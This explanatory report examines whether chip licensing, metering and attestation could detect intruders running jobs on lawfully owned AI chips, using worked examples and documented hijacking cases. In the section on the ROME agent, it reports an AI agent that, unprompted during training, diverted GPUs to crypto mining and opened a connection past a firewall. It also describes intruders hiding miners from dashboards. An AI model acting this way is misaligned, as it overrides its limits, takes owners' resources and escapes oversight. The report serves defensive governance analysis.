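# Can hardware-enabled governance mechanisms detect hijacked use of licensed AI chips?

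## What chip governance checks and what hijacked use is

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function in an AI chip, or in the server around it, that reports on the chip's use or limits that use for a policy purpose. Interest in HEMs grew mostly out of concern about smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep getting around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that they moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Once regulators approve a shipment, they have little way of telling where the chips end up, and HEMs would provide some of that evidence.

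In hijacked use, unlike smuggling, the chip stays with its lawful owner, and an intruder runs jobs on it without the owner's permission, usually over a network and perhaps from another country. The chip is genuine, the paperwork is in order, and an inspector who visited the data centre would find every chip in its rack. Mechanisms designed to catch smuggling may not detect hijacking at all, depending on what evidence a chip can produce about the work it does.

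### How a job reaches a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator sits in a server, called the host, often with several other accelerators. An ordinary processor in the host runs the operating system.

In a typical shared cluster, a researcher logs in to a user account with a password or digital key and submits a job, such as a training run that needs eight chips for twelve hours. A program called the scheduler queues the job, finds free chips and passes the job to their host computers. Each host's operating system starts the program, and driver software copies instructions and data onto the chips. The results come back by the same route. The path is much the same in a commercial cloud, where the account belongs to a customer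 and the provider sends a bill.

Along this path, the account system has a name, the scheduler has a record of which account asked for which chips and when, and the host has a list of running processes. The chip has instructions and data, which ordinarily don't identify the person who asked for the work or show whether that person had permission. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. These counters measure how hard the chip is working, but they don't identify who is using it.

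### What a signing key in the chip proves

Most HEM proposals rely on a secret number inside the chip, called a private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the chip generates a private key that never leaves the hardware and a mathematically linked public key that goes to the verifier. The verifier checks the evidence and may be the owner, a cloud provider, the chip maker or a regulator. The chip signs each measurement it sends out with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

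A valid signature shows that a particular device produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but only while the private key stays secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who read the key could load it onto a second chip, which could then answer location checks as if it were the first.

The signature shows which chip produced a reading, but not who ran the work it measured. For example, a chip might sign a report that it was busy for 20 of the last 24 hours. The report is true whether the owner's staff ran all 20 hours of work or a stranger ran six of them. A hijacker doesn't need to steal the key or forge anything, because the chip will sign an accurate report of the hijacked job.

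### Two kinds of licence

A chip can be "licensed" in two senses. One is that it has an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to ship it to a named buyer or place. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even when the company's facility is elsewhere.

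A chip licence is a signed digital message that lets a particular chip do a limited amount of work, after which the chip slows or stops until a new message arrives. O'Gara and colleagues call such a licence "unrelated" to export approval. Export licences are law today, but chip licences need on-chip metering, which Ansari classed in April 2026 as still requiring research and development. However, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that chip makers use firmware updates to tie early chip licences to the terms of an export licence.

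Recent export rules have begun to address who uses a chip remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, requires the exporter to certify that the recipient will screen customers to "prevent unauthorized remote access". Another rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires an exporter to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rules' measure of computing power. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule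 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with physical shipment.

Both rules are about customers. Screening covers only people who apply for an account, so it misses someone who steals one. An exporter also cannot know at the time of sale about a later break-in.

### What each mechanism was meant to catch

HEMs already exist in everyday devices. On an iPhone they stop the owner from installing unauthorised apps, an example from CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). For AI chips, the main proposals are these:

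- Offline licensing makes a chip depend on a supply of chip licences, so that a smuggled chip, or one whose holder has broken an agreement, runs out of permitted work.
- Location verification times a chip's replies to messages from servers in known places, to catch chips that someone has smuggled or resold into a prohibited region.
- Attestation is a signed report of what the hardware is and what software it loaded, and it should expose a counterfeit or altered device.
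- Compute accounting is a signed log of how much work the chip has done, for catching a developer who trains a model above a legal reporting threshold and keeps quiet about it.
- Workload classification uses telemetry (readings such as power, memory use and clock speed) to tell AI work from other computing, in case someone passes off a large training run as something else.
- Detailed workload verification compares a run with the operator's declared work, for example the dataset or the safety tests, to catch a false declaration.
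- Cluster configuration checks establish how many chips are wired together, to catch an operator who builds a larger training cluster than the rules allow or leaves some chips out of a report.

Ansari gives a longer list of 20 mechanisms, including some that need no new hardware, such as cloud billing records and customer identity checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one design for a general-purpose platform, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and could enforce a set of rules on it. A group of states or the chip's owner might write those rules. Rules written by the owner matter for hijacking because the owner decides which jobs have permission to run.

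### When the owner is the victim

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker can reach. O'Gara and colleagues write that, historically, much work on chip security protected users against people who wanted to read their data or take over their programs. In chip governance, "the users themselves could be attackers", and they have the chip on their own premises, with plenty of time to open it. That is why so much of the research concerns tamper-proof casings and chips that erase their own keys when someone breaks the seal. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, and gives the example of a company evading regulations. Ma and Forzani (2026) focus on AI models that misbehave in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, but they observe that existing governance proposals centre on people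 "who should not hold the chip".

Hijacked use reverses the model again. The owner is honest, and the attacker is an outsider who never touches the hardware.

Some of the hardest problems in the literature then no longer apply, such as stopping someone from grinding down the chip's packaging to read its key. The owner wants to find the intruder and will hand over logs, install extra monitoring software and answer questions, so cheap tools that would fail against a dishonest owner become usable. O'Gara and colleagues say that ordinary management software may be the easiest way to check how a cluster is wired when dealing with a "friendly actor".

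A smuggled chip is in the wrong country or the wrong hands, and a hardware-enabled mechanism can look for this mismatch between the chip and its permit. Hijacking a licensed chip creates no such mismatch. Even an honest owner can pass on false records if the hijacker controls the systems that keep them.

American legislation has, if anything, moved away from hijacked use. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, called for a study of mechanisms to detect "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A marked-up draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), appears to replace that phrase with "diversion" in the study's list of aims. In June 2026 Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) includes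 an initial assessment of whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Unauthorised use appears again only in a catch-all item for a study due up to two years after enactment. That study's list omits "workload verification methods", a phrase in the 2025 markup. Negotiations over the Act within the defence bill were still going on in mid-November, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

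### Three intruders

How much a mechanism can reveal depends on how far the intruder has got.

An account-level intruder submits jobs through the normal route, using a stolen or misused account or key. The scheduler records each job accurately to the minute, but under the name of someone who did not request it.

A host-level intruder controls the operating system of the server that holds the chip. The intruder can start a job without using the scheduler, so the job does not appear in the job records, and can falsify the host's reports about its own processes. Controlling the host does not by itself reveal the private key inside the chip.

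An administrator-level intruder controls the owner's management systems, including job records and licence requests. The records may therefore show an approved job that looks legitimate, because the intruder wrote both the job record and the approval. The intruder can also request more chip licences in the owner's name, and these requests would reach the licence provider from the usual place in the usual form.

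Any of the three could be an AI model instead of a human. Ma and Forzani's threat model includes one that runs as an autonomous agent with broad software access to the host.

### Four questions

A verifier who wants to know whether all is well with a chip could be asking any of four things:

1. Is this the right chip?
2. Is it in the right place?
3. Is the software approved?
4. Is the job authorised?

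A device-level guarantee is assurance that a chip is genuine, unaltered, licensed or in a given place. A workload-level guarantee covers what job is running on the chip, for whom and with whose permission. In hijacked use, the intruder runs work on the right chip in the right place, so confirming either fact does not expose the intruder.

A job that runs approved software isn't necessarily authorised, though the two are easy to confuse. An intruder who has gained access to an account may well use the same training program as the owner's staff, from the copy that the owner installed. Conversely, a researcher authorised to use the cluster might run a program that nobody has approved.

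A job is authorised if the owner, or someone acting for the owner, agreed to let this user run it. Readings of power or memory can't show whether the owner agreed, so the verifier has to find out some other way. Computer systems usually infer it from the login. Ma and Forzani describe the assumption as a chain of trust, in which an accountable human starts every process, so authorising the user is enough to make the process legitimate. They argue that AI agents break the chain, since an agent may act against the wishes of the honest person who launched it. A stolen password also breaks it, even when no AI is involved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes chip licences, leaves licences that would permit only approved workloads to future work.

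### An example with 64 chips

Suppose an owner has 64 lawfully exported chips, each with a valid chip licence. The owner's staff keep each chip busy 60% of the time. Over 10 days, an intruder uses another 25% of capacity, all of it during idle time. For simplicity, assume that each chip is always either running one job or idle, and that the intruder spreads the work evenly. Capacity over the 10 days is 64 chips × 24 hours × 10 days, or 15,360 chip-hours.

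| | Share of capacity | Chip-hours, all 64 chips | Hours per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised use | 60% | 9,216 | 144 |
| Hijacked use | 25% | 3,840 | 60 |
| Idle | 15% | 2,304 | 36 |
| Total | 100% | 15,360 | 240 |

The intruder has used the equivalent of 16 chips running continuously for the whole period, which accounts for about 29% of all the work the cluster did. The stolen time was all idle time, so no staff wait longer for results, and some idle time is left over.

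The cluster is also small by the standards of export law. The January 2026 rule caps H200-class chips at just under 21,000 units of total processing performance each. If the cluster used these chips, an intruder who controlled all 64 would have less than 1.35 million units, about 11% of the November threshold for remote access.

The share of time the chips are busy does rise, from 60% to 85%. A verifier who sees only the 85% figure would conclude that the cluster is well used.

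## How hijacked GPUs have been discovered

Most publicly known hijackings were discovered through network traffic, cloud providers' customer account records, or searches by outside researchers. The intruders were usually mining cryptocurrency, running long calculations that earn new coins. The victim pays for the electricity and hardware, which are a miner's main costs.

### The ROME agent

In one of the best-known cases, an AI agent rather than a human intruder hijacked the GPUs. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was building the agent, ROME, to write and run code. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident, which became widely known in March 2026 through news coverage such as Axios' *This AI agent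 freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first took this for an ordinary security problem, either misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

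The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had diverted GPU capacity from training to mining. It had also connected an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside computer in a way that can let commands back in past a firewall. The agent hadn't been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The team considers the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. Axios reports that the team responded by tightening the restrictions on the model.

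ROME most resembles an account-level intruder because its code ran as part of training that the team itself had started, so a check on who had submitted the job would have found nothing wrong. The firewall alerts revealed a problem but not its cause, which the team found only because it had logs of the agent's actions. Victims of human intruders seldom have such complete logs. The team does not report how much GPU time was lost.

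### Stolen cloud accounts

An intruder who steals a cloud customer's credentials can rent more chips in the customer's name, without needing to take over chips that are already running. The cloud provider owns the rented chips and bills the customer for them.

An intruder used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency in the accounts of several Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers, in a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. The credentials had nearly full administrator rights, and AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* reports that miners were running within 10 minutes of first access. The intruder set up groups of servers that could each grow to 999 machines, and configured some groups specifically to use GPU and machine-learning servers. It isn't clear how much of the mining ran on GPUs, because the one mining script that AWS describes in detail used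 ordinary processors.

AWS's security engineers spotted the campaign because similar techniques appeared in multiple customers' accounts, a pattern no single customer could have seen. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, also flagged the stolen credentials because someone was using them from an unfamiliar network and location to make requests unusual for those accounts.

Another intrusion that month came closer to hijacking GPUs for AI training. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes how an intruder found working AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrator rights within eight minutes. The intruder tried five times to rent one of AWS's most powerful GPU servers, but AWS had none free. They then launched a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips.

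A script that the intruder left behind would have set up such a server to train a language model. The script tried to fetch the training code from an address that doesn't exist, which Brucato and Clark take as a sign that an AI model wrote it. They don't know whether the intruder wanted to train a model or resell the computing time. The intruder shut the server down after five minutes, for unknown reasons. At the listed price of $32.77 an hour, the GPU time cost about $2.73, which is probably too little to trigger a billing alarm.

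Brucato and Clark, who work for the security company Sysdig, list warning signs that include no GPU readings and are nearly all records of account activity, such as new access keys or a sudden survey of everything the account contains.

Larger thefts show up on the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars from stolen access to hosted AI models. But a bill is a useful warning only for someone who rents. At the A100 price above, the 3,840 chip-hours stolen in the 64-chip example would add about $15,700 to a cloud bill. If the owner had bought the chips, the theft would add only to the electricity bill.

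Another advantage for cloud customers is that the provider can keep its own records of account activity. AWS did so in both of its cases, even though each intruder had administrator rights over a customer's account. A private data centre may have no such outside record.

### Exposed AI software

Some intruders don't need to steal credentials. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI jobs across the machines in a cluster. Its maintainers intend it for closed networks, but many users leave it open to the internet, where anyone can submit a job without logging in. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers, including some decoys for catching attackers.

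The intruders began with account-level access, then took control of host machines and installed miners, including on clusters of A100s. They gave the miners names that resembled ordinary system processes and aimed to use only about 60% of the processors so that the owner's work would keep running. But processor use reached 99% on some clusters, and rival groups shut down each other's miners and sometimes the owner's jobs.

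The owner's monitoring could also miss hijacked use. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory, because the miner ran as a separate process that the dashboard didn't count. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* also describes intruders who capped their GPU use and hid it from Ray's metrics.

Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign may have started in September 2024, about 14 months before they found it. Their employer, the security company Oligo, had noticed that some of its customers were running Ray and decided to look into the software again. They don't mention any victim raising an alarm, although the job histories on the compromised dashboards listed the intruders' commands.

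Censys, a company that scans the internet, discovered another campaign through the intruders' own server. The campaign targeted installations of ComfyUI, an open-source image-generation program that usually runs on GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes intruders running their own code on installations that required no login, then using the machines to mine cryptocurrency and relay internet traffic. More than 1,000 such installations were visible online. According to Heise's *ComfyUI servers*, Censys found the campaign on 12 March 2026, when it noticed a rapidly filling directory where the intruders seemed to be collecting the results of their own scans.

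| Case | Intruder's level | Job | Time to discovery | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Closest to account-level | Mining | Not given; alerts recurred over several runs | Firewall alerts about outgoing traffic |
| AWS mining campaign | Administrator-level, in a cloud account | Mining | Not given; miners ran within 10 minutes | Similar activity across accounts; cloud threat detection |
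| Eight-A100 server | Administrator-level, in a cloud account | Apparently model training | Not given; the intruder stopped after 5 minutes | Records of account activity |
| Ray clusters | Account-level, then host-level | Mining | Possibly 14 months | Outside researchers |
| ComfyUI servers | Able to run code on the host | Mining and relaying traffic | Unknown | An outside scan of the intruders' server |

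### How cloud providers detect mining

AWS looks for three main kinds of evidence. One is contact with a known mining pool. Miners usually join a pool, which divides the calculations among many machines and shares out the coins. Each machine has to keep contacting the pool to collect work and hand in results, so a provider with a list of pool addresses can watch for connections to them. The Ray intruders encrypted these connections to make them look like ordinary web browsing. Encryption doesn't hide a connection's destination, so the list still works until the intruder finds a pool or relay that isn't on it.

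AWS also looks for known mining programs. This requires monitoring software on the host, which an intruder with host-level access may be able to defeat. The remaining evidence is unusual account activity, such as a login from a new country or a sudden request for dozens of servers. GuardDuty can combine several such signals into one high-priority alert. Mining may also leave a pattern in the chip's power and memory readings, but none of these discoveries was reported to have come from such a pattern.

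### Why stolen AI work is harder to spot

Someone who steals computing time to train a model doesn't need to connect to a mining pool. The intruder has to bring in data and code and take out the finished model, but an AI company moves files like these every day. If the data is already on the victim's systems, there is even less traffic to notice.

A list of suspicious programs doesn't help much either. The script from the eight-A100 intrusion would have installed PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, along with other common AI libraries. A security tool that raised an alarm whenever PyTorch started on a GPU server would produce frequent false alarms.

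Inference, which means running a finished model to get answers, can be even harder to notice, because an intruder can download a model once and then exchange only short pieces of text with it. This has probably happened already. SiliconANGLE reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group with alleged links to China that is suspected of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into. This hid the group's prompts from the companies that sell access to AI models and monitor their use. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that the group had kept its access to some research networks for over a year. Ticong adds that AI jobs are easier to miss where computing use is already heavy, as it is at most organisations that own AI chips.

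Unusual account behaviour is the sign of hijacked mining most likely to also reveal hijacked AI work. In April 2026 an attacker used an exposed access token from GitHub, a site for sharing code, to start powerful GPU servers at a victim's expense. The attacker also sought a higher GPU limit for unauthorised AI work, according to SecurityBrief, and such a request leaves a record with the provider. However, this sign can't reveal a stolen job that resembles the account's normal work. If the intruder in the 64-chip example logged in through the owner's own network as a researcher who often trains models, and submitted jobs of the usual size, only the total amount of work would stand out.

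### Whether the chips helped

None of these reports credits a hardware-enabled mechanism with the discovery. The ROME team used system telemetry, which may have included GPU readings, to trace the firewall alerts to the agent, but only after the firewall had flagged the activity. In the Ray campaign, researchers spotted the dashboard's error from the GPU memory figure, but they were already investigating.

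This isn't strong evidence that such mechanisms would fail, because most of them weren't in place. The Ray case even suggests a use for a signed usage log. The chip's own reading could have contradicted the dashboard that showed 0%, but only if someone had compared the two.

### Cases nobody has found

Discovered cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of hijacking is, because detection tools target mining more than other uses. In a hypothetical example, if intruders ran 100 mining jobs and 100 training runs, and victims discovered 80 of the mining jobs but only 10 of the training runs, mining would make up 89% of known cases but only half of all cases.

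The sources are also biased towards certain kinds of attack. AWS, Sysdig, Oligo and Censys all sell security products or services, so they have a reason to publicise attacks that their tools can find. Outside researchers can find an exposed Ray server by scanning the internet, but they can't see a private cluster that an intruder entered with a stolen password. The known cases also leave out any theft that a company noticed but didn't disclose.

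Training on hijacked GPUs may also actually be rare. An intruder who wants money can start mining cryptocurrency within minutes on almost any machine. Training a large model takes many chips with fast connections between them, often for weeks, and the intruder loses unsaved work if the owner notices. Running a downloaded model is much easier, so the known cases are more likely to be missing inference than training.

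Nobody can calculate the size of that gap from the published cases. Even for Ray, where researchers could count the exposed servers, Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised.

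## Chip licences that expire

Offline licensing works against thieves and smugglers because a chip they take away stops receiving licences. A hijacked chip keeps receiving them, so licensing can reveal the hijacking only if the hijacker's work uses up each licence noticeably faster than usual.

### How a licence works

A detailed design for chips that already exist comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It would reach them as an update to their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device itself, and would work like this:

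1. The issuer, probably a regulator, writes a small file that names one chip by its device ID and gives the licence a serial number and an allowance of work. The issuer signs the file with a private key.
2. When the chip starts up, or uses up its last licence, it looks in its memory for another. The device ID must match its own, and the serial number must be higher than any it has used before. The signature must match the issuer's public key, which the firmware contains.
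3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for a new licence. If there isn't one, it sends an error message requesting more and refuses to compute.

The device ID prevents an owner from running several chips on one licence, and the serial number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

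Petrie thought in 2024 that a proof of concept might take three months, but two years later Ansari reported no working prototypes.

An attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat a single firmware check. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie therefore proposes building thousands of separate "security blocks" into each future chip. Each block controls a small, essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and has an allowance that is zero whenever the chip powers on. To increase the allowance, the block generates a random number and the issuer must sign a licence for that exact number, so an old licence can't be reused. Each operation the block permits then reduces the allowance by one.

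A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

That is a strong defence against someone who has stolen the chip, but a hijacker has no reason to attack the blocks, because the owner keeps them supplied with valid licences.

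### A commercial precedent

Intel has already sold processors with a broadly similar licensing system. Its On Demand scheme let buyers of fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors pay once to unlock a built-in feature, or pay according to use. The safeguards resembled Petrie's. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* tells customers to obtain a key for one processor's ID number, and to install multiple keys in the order they acquired them. Without a key, however, only the feature stayed locked, and the processor still ran.

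On Demand also had a meter that could support a signed report. According to Intel's technical documentation, the main counter recorded how long the processor had been powered up, by default in one-second steps. That may suit billing, but it would not reveal that someone had hijacked the processor while it would otherwise have been idle, because the counter runs whenever the processor is powered up.

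Intel seems to have ended the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025. Critics had objected to paying extra for circuits already inside processors they had bought. Owners of AI chips might object more strongly to a licence that can stop the chip altogether.

### Running a hijacked job

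If the intruder in the 64-chip example submits a job, it runs, because the chip has a genuine licence for its own device ID and allowance left on the meter. Petrie's checks don't cover who sent the job or what program it contains. The result is the same whether the intruder has one stolen password or controls the owner's whole management system. Even an intruder with administrator access couldn't forge a licence without the issuer's private key, but doesn't need to because the chip is already licensed.

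Whether the meter shows anything depends on what it counts. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates from earlier work at RAND, including uptime, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. The table below shows what four meters would read on each chip after 10 days. The energy figures use 72.5 watts for an idle chip, the average that *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives for H100s on the Kestrel supercomputer, and an assumed 600 watts for a busy one.

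| Meter, per chip | Staff only | Staff and intruder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 240 hours | 240 hours | None |
| Busy time | 144 hours | 204 hours | +42% |
| Arithmetic operations | 144 hours' worth | 204 hours' worth, if both do similar work | +42% |
| Energy | 93 kWh | 125 kWh | +34% |

An uptime meter gives the same reading whether or not an intruder is using the chip. An intruder's work raises energy use by a smaller percentage than it raises busy time, because an idle chip still uses some electricity.

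Petrie chose to meter clock cycles, partly because every AI chip can count them and partly because they track usage time, which is simple to regulate. The design subtracts cycles "while the chip is in use". Hijacked use shows clearly if that means only while a job is running, but it hardly shows if that means whenever the chip is powered on, because the meter then behaves much like an uptime counter. The distinction matters a great deal to a hijacking victim but little to a regulator who wants smuggled chips to stop working eventually.

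Counting operations works best when the intruder's jobs resemble the staff's. Most cryptocurrency mining on GPUs relies on integer arithmetic and memory access, so a meter that counted only floating-point operations, the kind common in AI training, could miss most of it. A language model generating text often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the meter would understate that workload too. Misuse would be harder to hide from a chip that metered several quantities, which O'Gara and colleagues also suggest as a protection against tampering.

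An energy allowance covers every kind of job, but energy is an imperfect measure of work. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. One GPU, an Nvidia L40S, drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but doing almost nothing, compared with about 35 watts once the program had closed. Across the cluster, this idle state made up 19.7% of the time that programs were running and 10.7% of the energy. A researcher who leaves a model loaded over a weekend would use up part of an energy allowance without the GPU doing any work.

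### Setting the allowance

Suppose the example chips have a meter that counts busy hours and receive a new licence every 10 days. If each licence covers all 240 hours, it never runs out before the next one arrives, however much the intruder uses the chips. An owner who wants to be free to use the chips fully would ask for this licence.

Suppose instead that the allowance is 70% of capacity, or 168 busy hours. The staff alone would use 144 hours and have 24 left over. With the intruder, each chip is busy 85% of the time, so the allowance runs out after 168 ÷ 0.85, or about 198 hours, early on day 9.

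A tighter allowance runs out sooner, but it also leaves the staff less room for a busy spell of their own.

| Allowance | Busy hours per chip | Runs out with the intruder | Rise in the staff's own work that would use it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | Never | 67% |
| 80% | 192 | Day 10 | 33% |
| 70% | 168 | Day 9 | 17% |
| 65% | 156 | Day 8 | 8% |

An intruder can also avoid exhausting the licence by using only the part of the allowance that staff leave unused. If the licence allows 70% of capacity and staff use 60%, a hijacker can take just under 10%. Over 10 days that is up to 1,536 chip-hours, or more than six chips running continuously. Some of the intruders who hijacked Ray clusters tried to limit their processor use even though no licence constrained them.

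### What running out early proves

A licence that runs out on day 9 is good evidence that the chip did more metered work than the allowance covered, but not that anyone hijacked the chip. The licence would run out at the same hour if a deadline pushed the staff's own use to 85%.

Such figures are normal for some owners. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports average utilisation of 83% and 85% on two large clusters at Meta. On either cluster, a 70% allowance would run out before the end of an average period, even without an intruder.

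A low average does not rule out false alarms either. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a university cluster of 219 GPUs whose average compute utilisation over one week was only 19.8%. The scheduler enforced fixed monthly quotas for groups of users, which were unrelated to chip licences. Bursts of jobs still used up whole quotas, leaving GPUs idle while other jobs waited. A chip licence set a little above average use would have the same problem.

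Restarts are another innocent cause of early licence requests. In both of Petrie's designs, switching off a chip wipes out the rest of its current allowance. A server that crashes on day 3 may need its next licence early, even if its chips have done less work than usual.

The owner could reduce these false alarms by setting an allowance for each chip and season based on past use. But if a hijacking started before the measurements, the hijacker's use would be counted as normal. The Ray campaign may have gone on for 14 months before researchers found it, long enough to distort a full year of figures.

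### Who would notice

If the chips stop on day 9, the staff will notice within minutes, because their own jobs will stop too. They will see an error message about a missing licence. The obvious response is to request a larger allowance, particularly if the team has been busy, and that would let the intruder run more computation.

The chips may not stop at all, though. Petrie wants licensing to be unobtrusive for approved owners, so the design lets software handle most renewals and ideally lets a chip store several licences in advance. A chip that finished one licence on day 9 would then move on to the next, and the only trace would be a change in how often the owner needs new licences. A licence for 168 busy hours lasts nearly 12 days when only staff use the chip, and a little over eight when the intruder uses it too.

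The issuer is well placed to see an owner's licence requests speed up, and an intruder who can reach the owner's job records can't reach the issuer's records from the owner's systems. The cloud provider had the same advantage in the AWS cases. However, a regulator that issues licences for a million chips would have little reason to ask why one company's requests had sped up, because companies that buy AI chips generally try to use them more.

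Smaller licences would reveal the change sooner. If each one covered 24 busy hours, a chip would normally need a new one after 40 hours, but after only 28 with the intruder, so the first early request would arrive on day 2. But smaller licences would create far more paperwork, with around 384 requests from this small cluster in an ordinary 10 days, and a single busy day would be enough to set off a false alarm.

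Petrie's firmware design may not be able to support such small licences either. One secure way to record used serial numbers is to burn them into one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. A chip that needed a licence every 40 hours would use almost 1,100 in five years. The security blocks avoid this limit because their random numbers need no permanent record. Petrie's calculations for them assume two licences a day.

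### Renewal as a checkpoint

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that an issuer could withhold new licences until auditors had received evidence that the chips' recent use complied with agreed rules. To help detect hijacking, that evidence would have to account for the metered hours, for example with job records that add up to the same total. The owner in the example would have to explain 204 busy hours per chip, and might discover the intruder in the process.

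An account-level intruder could pass this check, because the scheduler would have recorded every stolen hour under a real employee's name. The check would have to include asking the employee whether the jobs were theirs. A host-level intruder who bypassed the scheduler would leave 60 hours per chip that match no recorded job.

Petrie suggests that a licence application might state the chips' owner, purpose and location, and that an email or web form would be enough for chips cut off from the internet. An intruder with administrator access to the owner's systems can fill in the application correctly and claim that the company has a large training run coming up.

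The issuer could make this harder by phoning a named person at the company before approving an unusual increase. The call helps because it uses a channel the intruder doesn't control. This is an ordinary anti-fraud measure that needs no special hardware, and the licence only determines when the call takes place.

### Refusing to renew

An issuer that suspects hijacking can refuse to send more licences. CNAS proposes doing this when an owner obtained chips in breach of an export agreement or won't take part in a legally required check. In those cases, the owner who bears the loss is also at fault.

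Refusing to renew the licences on hijacked chips would take more computing time from the victim than from the intruder. If the licences on the example chips run out on day 9 and the issuer refuses to renew them, each chip sits unused for the last 42 hours of the period. The staff lose about 1,630 chip-hours of work, more than twice the 680 or so that the intruder loses. The intruder has already taken around 3,160 chip-hours by then, so refusal would prevent less than a fifth of the theft. O'Gara and colleagues mention a milder option, in which an unlicensed chip slows down or loses only some of its abilities, but this also affects every job on the chip. Only licences for individual jobs could stop the intruder without disrupting the staff's work.

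Refusing to issue new licences is also a slow way to stop hijacked chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* compares the mechanism to a deadman's switch, which acts when a signal fails to arrive. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a smuggled chip in an unknown, shielded building. If the issuer learned of the hijacking on day 2, chips with 168 hours of allowance left would still run until day 9. An intruder with administrator access who had stockpiled licences could keep a chip running longer, unless the issuer demanded signed proof that the chip had used up its earlier ones.

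The owner of hijacked chips knows where they are. Once the staff know about the intruder, they can close the stolen account, unplug the network cable or, as a last resort, switch off the servers. All of these are faster than waiting for a licence to lapse, and closing the account leaves everyone else's work untouched. Refusing to renew the licence would help mainly where the owner couldn't act, for example if an intruder had locked the staff out of a remote site.

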